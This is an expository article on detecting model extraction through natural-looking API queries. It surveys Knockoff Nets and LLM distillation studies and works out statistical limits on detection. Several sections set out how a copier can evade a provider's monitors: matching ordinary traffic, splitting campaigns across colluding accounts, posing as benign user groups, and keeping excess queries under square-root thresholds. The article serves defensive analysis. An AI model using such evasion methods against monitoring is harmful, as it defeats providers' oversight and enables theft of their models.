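# Can model extraction through ordinary-looking queries be detected?

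## How natural queries copy a model, and what the provider sees

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model's abilities by querying it and training another model on its answers. Many companies sell the use of a model while keeping its parameters and training data on their own servers. A customer sends an input through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program calls another, and gets back an answer, such as a label for a photograph or a few paragraphs of text. A customer who keeps enough of these answers can train a second model that does much the same job. This is hard to police because ordinary customers are also paying for answers.

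### The loop of query, answer and training

A copier collects inputs, sends them to the provider's model (which researchers call the victim), and stores each input with the victim's answer. The copier then trains their own model on these pairs, with an optimiser adjusting the model's parameters until its answers to the same inputs come close to the victim's.

For an image classifier the answer is usually a list of probabilities, one per class. Write $V_k(x)$ for the probability that the victim gives to class $k$ on image $x$, and $C_k(x)$ for the copy's. Training then minimises

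$$-\sum_k V_k(x)\,\log C_k(x)$$

added up over all the stored images. For any one image the sum is smallest when the two lists agree, so the copy picks up the runner-up classes as well as the top one.

Distillation, or training a student model on a teacher model's outputs, is an ordinary engineering technique that companies use to turn their own large models into smaller ones. It becomes extraction when the teacher's owner has not allowed it. The copier has only what the API returns, while an engineer distilling the company's own model usually also has its training images, their true labels and the raw scores inside the network.

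### Knockoff Nets

In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tested copying on four image classifiers they had built as victims: one for 256 kinds of everyday object, one for 200 bird species, one for 67 types of indoor scene, and one that grades retina scans on a five-step scale of diabetic eye disease. They queried each as a black box, sending it photographs that were not chosen for its task and receiving only probabilities. The photographs came from two public collections, ImageNet (1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories) and OpenImages (550,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr). Any overlap with the victims' classes was accidental, and there was none for the retina scans.

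They compared two ways of picking the photographs. The random copier draws them blindly from the collection. The adaptive copier learns from the answers so far which categories are worth drawing from, and scores each answer on up to three counts. The first is certainty, the gap between the victim's two most probable classes (a wide gap hints that the photograph lies near the victim's subject). The others are diversity across the output classes and disagreement between victim and copy. With 60,000 ImageNet queries per victim, the copies reached these accuracies on the victims' own test images:

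| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Copy, random queries | Copy, adaptive queries | Victim's classes also in ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 78.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% | 42% |
| Bird species | 76.5% | 68.0% | 69.7% | 1% |
| Indoor scenes | 74.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% | 15% |
| Retina scans | 58.1% | 47.7% | 44.6% | 0% |

Across both public collections, random queries recovered 81 to 96 percent of the victim's accuracy. The bird result is the striking one, because the copy had never met more than nine-tenths of the species before the test. (It did take 60,000 queries, about ten times the number of photographs in the victim's own training set.)

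Choosing queries adaptively helped less than one might expect. With ImageNet photographs, it did slightly worse than random selection at copying the retina-scan classifier, because that model's answers were all confident and so gave the copier no basis for choosing the next query. The large savings came only when the pool of photographs also contained the victim's own training images. With that pool, the adaptive copier needed 10,000 queries to copy the bird classifier as well as random selection did with 60,000.

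Orekondy and his co-authors also tried copying a commercial service that reports facial characteristics. Their copies reached 76 to 82 percent of the service's performance for about $30 of queries, at a time when such services charged one or two dollars per thousand. But the queries in this test, the only one against a real service, were on topic. The researchers sent photographs of faces because a picture without a face would have returned nothing.

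The result has held up, with limits. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, repeated the attack on five victims with 100,000 ImageNet photographs each and recovered 75 to 97 percent of the victims' accuracy. But victim and copy both started from networks already trained on ImageNet. When the victim was instead a small network that they had trained from scratch on traffic signs, its accuracy was 91.5 percent and the copy's was only 54.5 percent. When the bird classifier returned only a label instead of probabilities, the copy's accuracy fell from 54.8 to 18.0 percent, though for traffic signs it hardly changed. The photographs also have to be varied. When the copies were trained only on retina scans, those of the four victims built to classify other images reached between 3.9 and 41.9 percent accuracy. Knockoff Nets is still a standard procedure, and *Model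 Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of two extraction attacks.

### From photographs to prompts

The loop carries over to language models with little change. The queries are prompts and the answers are texts. For a prompt $q$ and an answer made of tokens $a_1,\dots,a_T$ (words or pieces of words), the student's training minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log S(a_t \mid q, a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}),$$

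where $S$ is the probability that the student gives to the next token. In other words, the student learns to make the teacher's text likely. Prompts are easy to come by. Public instruction datasets hold large numbers of ready-made tasks, and a relay, a service that forwards its own customers' requests to another company's model, has real users' prompts and can keep the answers.

In *DistillGuard*, a single-author preprint, Jiang (2026) used answers from a teacher model, Qwen3-14B, to train a smaller student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The teacher was an open model with 14 billion parameters, standing in for a proprietary one. The 10,000 prompts comprised 3,000 competition mathematics problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests such as summaries and creative writing. Jiang sent each prompt once and fine-tuned the student on the prompts and the unedited answers. The student then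 solved 67.8 percent of a 500-problem mathematics test and 91.5 percent of a set of programming problems. Jiang was testing defences that alter the answers, so these scores serve as a baseline for measuring how much a defence reduces the student's performance. They do not show how much the student gained from copying, and it was already a capable model before the fine-tuning.

As a defence, Jiang stripped the worked steps from the teacher's answers and left only the final results. The student's mathematics score dropped to 31.4 percent, but its programming was unaffected. This suggests that the worked steps carry much of what a student can learn from a text answer. If so, a student would learn much more from one such answer than from one class label. Alternatively, a student trained on only final results may stop working through problems that it could already solve.

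Jiang also states that an API provider cannot distinguish a distillation query from a legitimate one, but the preprint does not evaluate query detection. The claim is plausible for a single prompt, since any one of those 3,000 competition problems could come from a student doing homework, but it is less plausible for an account that sends all 3,000.

### Natural queries and matching traffic

A natural query is one that the copier takes from real data or real users, rather than computing it to probe the model. Computed queries often have an odd form or arrive in an odd sequence, which can reveal the copying. Natural queries avoid these signs, but they may still look different from customers' queries.

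A natural query can still be unusual for the service that receives it. For example, a photograph of a dog is natural, but birdwatchers using a service that identifies birds would rarely send one. Orekondy and his co-authors mention dog photographs sent to a bird classifier as a risk for the copier, who may be paying for useless answers. The same photographs also give the provider a clue that someone may be copying its model.

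Matching traffic has the same joint probability distribution as the service's ordinary traffic, so it can contain only the kind of query a birdwatcher might send. Even if every query is of this kind, the traffic may not match. Suppose one in 10,000 photographs from ordinary customers shows a certain rare warbler, and a copier sends equal numbers of photographs of each of the 200 species. Each photograph could have come from a birdwatcher, but the warbler appears once in every 200 queries, 50 times as often as in ordinary traffic. Because the distribution is joint, the copier's queries must have the right mix and must also follow one another and group within an account as real customers' queries do.

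Research papers tend to draw the line differently, calling data "in-distribution" when it resembles the victim's training set. But a training set with equal numbers of every species is not a sample of what customers send. In *How to Steer Your Adversary*, Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022) separate "distribution-aware" copiers, whose queries share their subject matter with the training data, from "knowledge-limited" ones, whose queries do not. They assume that both mimic benign customers, and point out that the provider may therefore not know it is under attack. Mimicry here means only that the queries are not specially crafted and are not sent in a revealing order. A knowledge-limited copier could meet that condition by sending a bird service pictures of furniture, which would still be rather easy to notice.

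The case that copying is hard to detect is stronger when the copier has better data. Atli and colleagues built a filter for off-topic images, but they concede that it would fail against someone who knows what the service is for and has a large stock of suitable photographs. They argue that this person's queries would not differ from a benign client's. They did not run that attack, and their argument is based on closeness to the training data, so it supports the claim that individual queries are hard to tell apart better than the claim that the attack is undetectable.

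A copier with enough on-topic data probably loses little accuracy by staying on topic. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) measured what on-topic and off-topic queries each contribute, using a classifier that sorted small photographs into ten classes with 95.5 percent accuracy. A copier who queried it with a random tenth of the classifier's own training images got a copy with 79.2 percent accuracy, and one who used half of them got 92.1 percent. Adding off-topic queries helped a great deal when the copier held only 1 percent of the training images, but added at most 1.4 percent when the copier held half.

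Their explanation starts with a toy model that classifies points by which side of a line they fall on. Customers care only about the middle stretch of the line. If the line continues straight beyond the middle, two queries anywhere along it are enough to recover all of it. If it bends outside the middle, queries there reveal much less about the middle, and the copier needs more of them. On this account, dog photographs help to copy a bird classifier to the extent that its behaviour on dogs follows the same pattern as its behaviour on birds.

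So the photographs that make the best copy are also, roughly, the ones that attract the least notice, but they are hard for the copier to get. Shafran and colleagues found that a copier with enough on-topic data did about as well with the true labels as with the victim's probabilities, so the victim was little more than a source of labels. They conclude that the practical threat is often exaggerated. However, they tested classifiers, and a language model's worked answer is harder to get elsewhere than a label.

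### Four layers of evidence

A provider who suspects copying can look in four places.

1. One query. The provider judges a single photograph or prompt by itself. The dog may stand out here. The robin does not.
2. One account's history. The provider looks at everything that an account has sent: how much, in what mix, in what order. The surplus of rare warblers can appear here, provided that the account sends enough photographs for a surplus to show.
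3. The pooled traffic of many accounts. A campaign, meaning all the queries sent for one extraction effort, need not come from one account. Spread over 600 colluding accounts, 60,000 queries come to 100 each, which is no great number for a keen birdwatcher. The surplus may still be there in the total.
4. Account records. These are data about the account and not about its queries: payment, network, device, identity and timing. They can tie accounts to one operator whatever those accounts send.

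A query-only monitor sees the queries and which account sent each, so it can use the first three layers. A detector that handles every query in isolation gives the same result however many accounts the copier opens, as Atli and colleagues note of their own filter. Detectors that depend on an account's history lose evidence as the copier spreads the campaign over more accounts. The same researchers thought a provider would be unlikely to catch a widely distributed campaign with such detectors, but they did not test this experimentally.

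### Two rates

Two numbers describe how well any detector performs. The false-alarm rate is the share of accounts (or time windows) with no campaign that it flags. The detection rate, which statisticians call power, is the share of campaigns, or of windows containing one, that it flags.

Suppose that a service has 10,000 ordinary accounts and 10 copying campaigns, each run from a single account. A detector flags 100 of the ordinary accounts and 9 of the campaigns, giving it a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and a detection rate of 90 percent. Only 9 of the 109 flagged accounts belong to copiers, so closing every flagged account would shut out about eleven innocent customers for each copier. For at least half of the flagged accounts to belong to copiers at the same detection rate, the detector could flag no more than 9 ordinary accounts, a false-alarm rate of 0.09 percent. Campaigns are presumably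 rare among accounts, so a useful detector needs a very low false-alarm rate, but a stricter threshold usually lowers the detection rate too.

A detector does no better than chance when its two rates are equal. One that picked 1 percent of accounts at random, for example, would on average flag 1 percent of the ordinary accounts and 1 percent of the campaigns. If each of the copier's photographs, taken alone, is as likely to have come from a birdwatcher, the provider can do no better than this by examining single queries, so the first layer gives it no evidence of copying.

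## Working out what statistics allow

Whether the provider examines one photograph, an account's history or a week of pooled traffic, it has to decide which of two probability distributions the data came from: $P_0$, the distribution without a campaign, or $P_1$, the distribution with one. The distance between $P_0$ and $P_1$ limits how accurate any detector can be, regardless of its design or computing power.

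### The total variation bound

A detector amounts to a set $R$ of observations on which it raises an alarm. Its false-alarm rate is $\alpha = P_0(R)$ and its detection rate is $P_1(R)$. The total variation distance is the largest gap between these rates that any set can produce:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)=\max_R\,[P_1(R)-P_0(R)]=\tfrac12\sum_x |P_1(x)-P_0(x)|.$$

It follows at once that

$$\text{detection rate}\;\le\;\alpha+\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1).$$

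Suppose that ordinary queries to a bird-identification service are 70 percent garden birds, 25 percent water birds and 5 percent rarities, while a copier's queries are 40, 35 and 25 percent. The differences are 30, 10 and 20 points, and half their sum is 30 points, which is the most by which a detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate. A detector that flags every water bird and every rarity reaches this bound, with a false-alarm rate of 30 percent and a detection rate of 60 percent. A detector that flags only rarities has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a detection rate of 25 percent, well below the 35 percent that the bound allows. The bound holds at every false-alarm rate, but a detector can reach it only at some of them.

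Research on covert radio, where a sender tries to transmit without a listener noticing, starts from the same fact. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) state in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* that the false-alarm and miss rates of the listener's best test add up to $1-\mathrm{TV}$. A sender who keeps $\mathrm{TV}$ below a small $\varepsilon$ therefore keeps the detection rate within $\varepsilon$ of the false-alarm rate at every threshold.

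Total variation is awkward to compute for long series of observations, so both fields usually work with relative entropy,

$$D(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm). It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it adds up: $n$ independent observations carry $n$ times the relative entropy of one. Pinsker's inequality ties it back to total variation:

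$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{nD/2}.$$

If the relative entropy is 0.0002 nats per query, a detector that sees 100 queries can do at most 10 percentage points better than chance. By 10,000 queries, this bound no longer limits how well a detector could do.

When a copier's traffic matches ordinary traffic, the relative entropy is zero, so the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate no matter how much data the provider collects. If the copier matched only the frequencies of the photographs and sent them in an unusual order, the relative entropy would be positive if the provider recorded the order and zero otherwise.

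### The parallel with hidden messages

Steganography means hiding a message inside innocent-looking communication so that a watcher does not learn that the message exists. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) gave it a cryptographic definition. A watcher, called the warden, sees a communication and guesses whether it contains a hidden message. The warden's advantage is its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. The system is secure if no efficient warden has more than a negligible advantage.

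The definition assumes a strong warden, who may know the hiding method and the distribution of innocent communication, and may even choose the messages to be hidden, but does not have the secret key. Hopper and colleagues also define innocent communication as a distribution over whole sequences. In their example, a computer sends numbered packets of data. If only odd numbers ever appeared, the warden would be suspicious, even though each packet is normal by itself.

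They proved that a sender who can hide messages in this sense must be able to draw samples of innocent communication, because if nobody can tell the sender's output from innocent communication, the hiding program is itself a source of such samples. Their construction draws innocent documents until one happens to encode the next piece of the message under the secret key, then sends that one.

A copier has an easier task in one respect, since the queries need not encode anything. What the copier wants is in the answers. But the copier also needs queries that are worth answering, and the need for samples carries over. Someone who cannot sample a service's real traffic has no guarantee of matching it, and a public collection of prompts is a sample of some other traffic. (A relay, which forwards real customers' requests, comes closest to having the right source.)

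### Ordinary groups that behave like a campaign

A copier's campaign may only have to resemble one group of ordinary users, even if it looks nothing like the average customer. For example, hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts send templated prompts from several accounts.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, a single-author preprint, works out what this does to detection. Let $G$ be the event that a certain benign group appears in a week, and let $\pi$ be its probability. Assume that the group's queries have the same joint distribution as the campaign's, and that they are independent of everything else in the week. A week with a campaign then has exactly the distribution of a campaign-free week in which the group appears. For any alarm set $R$ with false-alarm rate at most $\alpha$,

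$$P_1(R)=P_0(R\mid G)=\frac{P_0(R\cap G)}{\pi}\le\frac{P_0(R)}{\pi}\le\frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

If $\alpha=1\%$ and $\pi=25\%$, the provider accepts 100 false alarms in 10,000 weeks without a campaign, and 2,500 of those weeks contain the group. Even if all 100 false alarms fell in those 2,500 weeks, the detector would fire in only 4 percent of them. A week with a campaign looks like one of those 2,500 weeks, so the detection rate is also at most 4 percent.

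The total variation bound is far weaker in this example. The two distributions can be as much as 0.75 apart, which would permit a detection rate of 76 percent at the same false-alarm rate. The distance is this large because a detector could flag every week containing such a group, which would catch every campaign but also raise an alarm in a quarter of campaign-free weeks. A provider who needs few false alarms cannot use that detector, and the $\alpha/\pi$ bound limits the detection rate of the detectors it can use.

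The limit on detection depends on how common the group is. At $\alpha=1\%$, a group that appears in 5 percent of weeks limits detection to 20 percent, and one that appears in 1 percent of weeks or fewer imposes no limit. The 25 percent figure is an example, and each provider would have to measure its own.

The independence assumption also matters, because a real homework deadline probably brings other signs with it, such as more students asking about essays and a surge on Sunday evening. A campaign that imitated the homework group in the middle of the summer holidays would lack those signs, and a detector that considered the rest of the week's traffic could use their absence to identify it. The proof is a few lines long and easy to check, but it is unclear how often real traffic meets its conditions. Khilar concludes that, in practice, a lasting defence needs some feature whose distribution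 differs between campaigns and benign groups.

### A small difference and the time it takes to see it

Most copiers' queries will not match ordinary traffic exactly. Evidence of even a small difference accumulates as the campaign continues, and the provider needs to know how long to wait before deciding. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, worked out the theory of tests that take one observation at a time and stop when there is enough evidence.

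Each week the provider computes the probability of that week's data under $P_1$ and under $P_0$, and adds the logarithm of the ratio $P_1/P_0$ to a running total. It raises the alarm when the total reaches $\ln(1/\alpha)$, which is about 4.6 for $\alpha=1\%$. Without a campaign, the ratio averages exactly 1 each week, so the product of the weekly ratios behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with one dollar, bets at fair odds and never borrows. That gambler has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100 dollars, so the chance of a false alarm is also at most 1 percent, however long the monitoring lasts.

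With a campaign present, the total rises by $D(P_1\|P_0)$ in an average week. Here $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the distributions of one week's data, and the weeks must be independent. The expected waiting time is therefore about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D(P_1\|P_0)}\ \text{weeks}.$$

At half a nat per week the provider waits about nine weeks, and at a twentieth of a nat about 92. In Wald's full test, the provider also stops and clears the traffic if the total falls below a lower threshold. This misses some campaigns but shortens the wait. Allowing a miss rate of 10 percent lowers the numerator from 4.6 to about 3.8. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that this test needs the fewest observations on average among all tests with error rates no higher.

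The copier who photographs 200 species equally often sends a certain warbler once in 200 queries instead of once in 10,000. By the formula, a provider that records only whether each photograph shows this warbler gains about 0.0147 nats per query, so it needs roughly 314 queries to reach 4.6 nats. An account that sends 100 photographs supplies about 1.5 nats, too little for an alarm. All 600 accounts of a 60,000-query campaign would supply about 880 nats if the provider knew which accounts to combine.

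Imperfect mimicry therefore delays a copier's detection. Cutting the difference to a tenth makes detection take ten times as long, but an ideal detector will eventually catch the copier as long as some difference remains and the campaign continues.

A real provider is slower, because it never knows $P_1$ and has to estimate $P_0$ from past weeks. Khilar's substitute ranks each week's score against scores from past campaign-free windows and turns the rank into a factor that averages at most 1 when there is no campaign. The factors multiply like Wald's ratios, but no week can rank higher than first, which limits the evidence a single week can add. With 320 past windows the limit is about 2.24 nats, so even a blatant campaign takes three weeks to reach 4.6 nats.

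Uncertainty about ordinary traffic is more damaging. If the provider knows only that $P_0$ belongs to some family of distributions, the denominator becomes the relative entropy between the campaign and the closest member of that family. If a plausible ordinary week looks just like the campaign, the denominator is zero and the wait is infinite.

### The least detectable campaign

How small can a copier make the difference while still collecting something useful? Let $S$ be the set of prompts useful to the copier, such as mathematical prompts for a copier who wants mathematical skill. Let $B$ be the distribution of one ordinary query and $p$ the share of ordinary queries that fall in $S$. The copier's queries follow a distribution $Q$ that puts a larger share, $c$, in $S$.

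The relative entropy of a campaign query splits into three parts:

$$D(Q\|B)=d(c\|p)+c\,D(Q_S\|B_S)+(1-c)\,D(Q_{\bar S}\|B_{\bar S}),$$

where the subscripts $S$ and $\bar S$ mean "given that the query lies inside (or outside) the useful region", and

$$d(c\|p)=c\ln\frac{c}{p}+(1-c)\ln\frac{1-c}{1-p}.$$

The term $d(c\|p)$ depends only on the two shares. The other terms measure how far the copier's useful prompts differ from ordinary useful prompts, and the copier's remaining prompts from ordinary remaining prompts. Neither can be negative, and both vanish when the copier follows the ordinary mix within each region. The least detectable campaign with a useful share $c$ is therefore

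$$Q^*=c\,B_S+(1-c)\,B_{\bar S},$$

and it carries $d(c\|p)$ nats per query. Khilar reaches the same answer by a different route, an older theorem about the distribution closest to a given one under a constraint.

So the hardest campaign to detect uses real prompts, sampled more heavily from the useful region, rather than textbook problems rewritten as chat. Its mathematical prompts have the same mixture of levels, topics and spelling mistakes as ordinary users' mathematical prompts. This constrains the copier, who might prefer harder or cleaner problems.

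Khilar measured $p$ in WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT, and found that 1.48 percent of ordinary queries lay in the useful region. The table shows the formula's results for that figure at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, if the defender knows the region and which accounts to watch.

| Useful share of the campaign | Nats per query | Queries until detection, on average | Useful queries among them |
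|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0008 | 5,500 | 110 |
| 5% | 0.026 | 175 | 9 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 42 | 4 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 9 | 2 |
| 50% | 1.42 | 3.2 | 2 |

A campaign in which half the queries are useful can be detected after an average of between four and five queries. Each useful query adds $\ln(0.5/0.0148)$, or 3.5 nats, to the running total, and each of the others subtracts about 0.7, so two useful queries close together are usually enough to cross the threshold. Wald's approximation gives three or four queries because it ignores how far the total overshoots the threshold. Khilar built a campaign of this kind, and it almost always evaded the detectors tested on it, though those detectors did not know which accounts to watch. A student model learned much less from it than from an undisguised campaign.

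### The square-root law

The table's top row suggests a patient strategy in which the campaign sends only slightly more useful queries than ordinary users do. When $c$ is close to $p$,

$$d(c\|p)\approx\frac{(c-p)^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

The square is what makes small departures so cheap, since halving the excess share cuts the evidence per query to a quarter. Over $n$ queries, a campaign with $m$ useful queries beyond the expected $pn$ accumulates about $m^2/(2p(1-p)n)$ nats. Setting this equal to Wald's threshold gives

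$$m^*\approx\sqrt{2p(1-p)\,n\ln(1/\alpha)}.$$

A campaign of 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks makes 19,680 queries. At the ordinary share of 1.48 percent, about 291 would be useful anyway. Under the formula, the campaign can include about 51 more, for a total of 342, which raises the useful share to 1.74 percent. Over 48 weeks, the expected number would quadruple to about 1,165, but the permitted excess would only double, to about 103.

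At 51 extra useful queries, the evidence reaches the alarm threshold on average, so many campaigns of that size would already have set off an alarm. The ordinary count of useful queries has a standard deviation of about 17, so 51 is three standard deviations. A defender who counted only once, at the end of the twelve weeks, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would catch roughly three-quarters of these campaigns. To be sure of keeping the detection rate within ten percentage points of the false-alarm rate, the copier would have to send no more than about three extra queries in twelve weeks, the limit given by Pinsker's inequality.

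Square-root laws of this kind are older than the interest in copying language models. Bash and colleagues derived theirs for a radio signal hidden in random noise. The evidence in each reading grows with the square of the signal's power, so to stay hidden over $n$ readings, the sender must lower the power in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The length of the message that gets through then grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$. If the sender tries to send more than that, either the listener's chance of detecting the signal approaches certainty or the receiver cannot decode the message reliably. Steganography has a similar rule. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives the example of a cover (the innocent file that carries the message) that is four times as large as another but can hold only twice as long a hidden message at the same risk of detection.

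The square root law holds only under certain conditions, and *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises treating it with caution, because in some models of steganography the hidden message can grow in proportion to $n$. The proof by Wang, Wornell and Zheng in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (2015) requires that no mixture of the sender's signals looks exactly like silence to the watcher. Otherwise the sender could use that mixture and be indistinguishable from silence. The 291 queries play a similar part in model extraction. They don't make the copier easier to detect, and their number grows in direct proportion to the traffic, so the square root law limits only the queries beyond them.

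This makes the ordinary share $p$ more important than the square root. On a mathematics-tutoring service where 14.8 percent of queries were useful to the copier, a campaign of the same size would collect about 2,900 useful answers at the ordinary rate. The formula would allow only about 150 more, so the copier would hardly need the excess.

The provider must also know $p$ accurately. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) notes that a radio sender can exceed the square-root limit when the listener is unsure how strong the background noise is. The same applies to queries. Suppose the provider knows only that the ordinary share is between 1.2 and 1.8 percent, because interests change from season to season. A campaign can then stay at 1.8 percent indefinitely. Its extra useful queries grow in proportion to time, reaching about 63 in twelve weeks and 252 in 48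 weeks.

### When the provider does not know the accounts

So far we have assumed that the defender knows which skill the copier is after and which accounts to watch. A real provider knows neither, and these two gaps in knowledge make detection harder by very different amounts.

A provider that doesn't know which skill is being targeted needs only a few more queries to detect the campaign. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate regions, all as rare as mathematics. The provider can keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1 percent by running 1,000 tests, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.001 percent. This raises the threshold from 4.6 to 11.5 nats, so detecting a half-useful campaign takes about eight queries instead of three or four.

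The same reasoning extends to the accounts, at a higher price. Fifty colluding accounts among 100,000 could be any of about $10^{185}$ groups. The logarithm of that number is about 427, so the threshold becomes 432 nats, and the campaign would have to send about 300 queries to reach it. Spread over 50 accounts, that is only six each. On this calculation a campaign of 1,640 queries a week would not survive its first week, if the provider could somehow test all the groups. (No computer could do so one by one.)

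The calculation is also too favourable to the provider for a statistical reason. It treats every ordinary account as a random sample of ordinary traffic, but a student revising for an examination may ask only about mathematics for a week. In Khilar's data, about 0.25 percent of ordinary accounts focused mainly on the useful task in a given week. Among 100,000 accounts, that is 250, and any fifty of them would look at least as suspicious as the campaign.

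Each colluding account could therefore pose as one of these users. If its queries have the distribution that such users' queries have, nothing in them distinguishes it, and the only evidence left is that there are too many accounts of this type. Let $A$ be the number of accounts, $q$ the ordinary share of the type and $K$ the number of posing accounts. The count of such accounts normally averages $Aq$ and has a variance of $Aq(1-q)$. The campaign shifts it by $K(1-q)$, since a share $q$ of the accounts would have been of this type anyway. For a small shift the relative entropy is half the squared shift divided by the variance, which comes to $K^2(1-q)/(2Aq)$ nats per week. Over $w$ weeks the evidence reaches Wald's threshold at

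$$K^*\approx\sqrt{\frac{2Aq\ln(1/\alpha)}{w(1-q)}}.$$

With 100,000 accounts and twelve weeks, $K^*$ is about 14. An additional 14 accounts are hard to notice in any single week, because the ordinary count of 250 varies by about 16 either way, but a steady surplus of that size becomes noticeable over twelve weeks.

If each of the 14 posing accounts sent 30 useful prompts a week, together they would send about 5,000 in twelve weeks. By comparison, the defender who knew the accounts held a campaign to 342 prompts. The limit of 14 also depends on a stable ordinary share. If that share drifted from 0.25 to 0.27 percent, 20 more accounts would appear without any campaign. Even a provider certain that it has 264 accounts of a type that usually numbers 250 cannot tell from these counts which 14 to close.

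### Limits relative to what the provider observes

Each of these limits holds for a particular set of observations. Discarding information can only bring two distributions closer together, and adding information can only move them apart or leave them where they are. For queries $X$ and some further observation $Y$, such as how each account pays,

$$D\big(P_1(X,Y)\,\|\,P_0(X,Y)\big)=D\big(P_1(X)\,\|\,P_0(X)\big)+D\big(P_1(Y|X)\,\|\,P_0(Y|X)\big),$$

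with the last term averaged over the queries that a campaign would send. When queries match ordinary traffic perfectly, the term for $X$ is zero, but the term for $Y$ need not be. Fifty accounts with flawless queries and one payment card between them are undetectable to a query-only monitor and rather conspicuous to the billing department.

A monitor rarely works on the full text of the queries. It may reduce each one to a topic, or to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare only those. If two sets of queries have the same distribution of topics but differ in style, a topic monitor can't tell them apart, though a monitor that used the full text might. A copier who matches the features one detector uses may therefore still produce traffic that differs from ordinary queries in other ways.

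The bound for imitated groups changes in the same way. Suppose a benign group with the campaign's query distribution appears in 25 percent of weeks, but in only 0.5 percent of weeks does such a group also have accounts that were all opened on the same day, as the campaign's were. If a provider sees only queries, $\pi$ is 25 percent, and the provider can detect at most 4 percent of campaigns at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. If it also sees the opening dates, $\pi$ is 0.5 percent, which is smaller than $\alpha$, so the bound no longer rules out catching every campaign.

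## Allowing for limits on computation

The limits so far apply even to a detector with unlimited computing power, but a real monitor also has to finish its calculations. Two kinds of traffic can differ so much that an ideal detector would almost never confuse them, even though no program can tell them apart in a reasonable time. Theorists call a program efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input size. Hopper and colleagues had this limit in mind when they defined steganography as secure if no efficient warden can detect it.

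### Random examples and chosen queries

A learner can find out about an unknown function from random examples, which are randomly drawn inputs shown with their answers, or by choosing inputs and asking for the answers. Theorists call these requests membership queries. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) described extraction as learning from membership queries, with the victim supplying the labels.

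A parity function works like a panel with 1,000 switches and one lamp, which lights when an odd number of the switches in a secret set are on. A learner who chooses the settings can find the set with 1,000 queries by turning on one switch at a time. A learner who sees random examples needs only slightly more than 1,000, because each example gives an equation about the set, and the learner can solve the equations by adding them together to eliminate unknowns.

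Suppose the lamp is wrong 10 percent of the time, at random. The learner who chooses can try each switch five times and take a majority vote, which is right 99 percent of the time. But when the learner with random examples adds equations together, their errors accumulate. The sum of two equations is wrong 18 percent of the time, and the sum of twenty is wrong 49.4 percent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. The learner could instead pick 1,000 examples and hope that every one is correct, but that happens about once in $10^{46}$ attempts.

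### Learning Parity with Noise

The Learning Parity with Noise (LPN) assumption is that no efficient algorithm gets around this difficulty. Let the rows of a matrix $A$ be the random settings, let $s$ mark the switches in the secret set, and let $e$ mark the errors, each entry being 1 with probability $\mu$. The lamp readings are then

$$y = As \oplus e,$$

where $\oplus$ is addition with $1+1=0$. One form of the assumption is that no efficient algorithm can recover $s$ from $A$ and $y$. Another is that no efficient algorithm can tell the readings from a list $r$ of coin tosses. For every efficient detector $D$,

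$$\big|\Pr[D(A,y)=1]-\Pr[D(A,r)=1]\big|\ \text{is negligible.}$$

The two forms are equivalent, in that an efficient algorithm for either problem yields one for the other. The expression between the bars is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate.

A detector with unlimited computing power could easily distinguish the readings from coin tosses. Given 10,000 readings, it could try all $2^{1000}$ possible secret sets. The right set would agree with about 9,000 readings, whereas with coin tosses even the best set would agree with fewer than 7,000. The total variation distance is therefore close to 1, and the bound based on it allows almost perfect detection. The only obstacle is computational difficulty, which nobody has proved but cryptographers widely assume.

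### Covert learning

In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) asked whether someone can learn a function through chosen queries while an observer who sees every query and answer learns almost nothing. Their motivating case is a biologist who has to run her experiments in a laboratory where anyone can watch. As far as Canetti and Karchmer knew, anyone who watched an existing algorithm run could learn the function too. One standard algorithm is also easy to recognize because it sends pairs of inputs that differ in a single bit, whereas two random 1,000-bit inputs differ in about 500.

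A covert learning algorithm has to meet two conditions:

- **Completeness.** With high probability, the learner ends up with a copy nearly as good as the best function in the class it is considering.
- **Privacy.** There is an efficient simulator that receives only random examples of the function and produces a fake record of queries and answers. No efficient observer can tell the fake record from the real one.

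An observer could therefore have worked out from random examples anything it can efficiently work out from the real record. The observer also cannot infer what class of function the learner was considering, because the simulator does not have that information either.

*Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) calls these two kinds of secrecy target-covertness and strategy-covertness. A provider that watches its own API already knows the target, so only strategy-covertness matters here. Canetti and Karchmer's general definition covers this case because it lets the observer choose the function.

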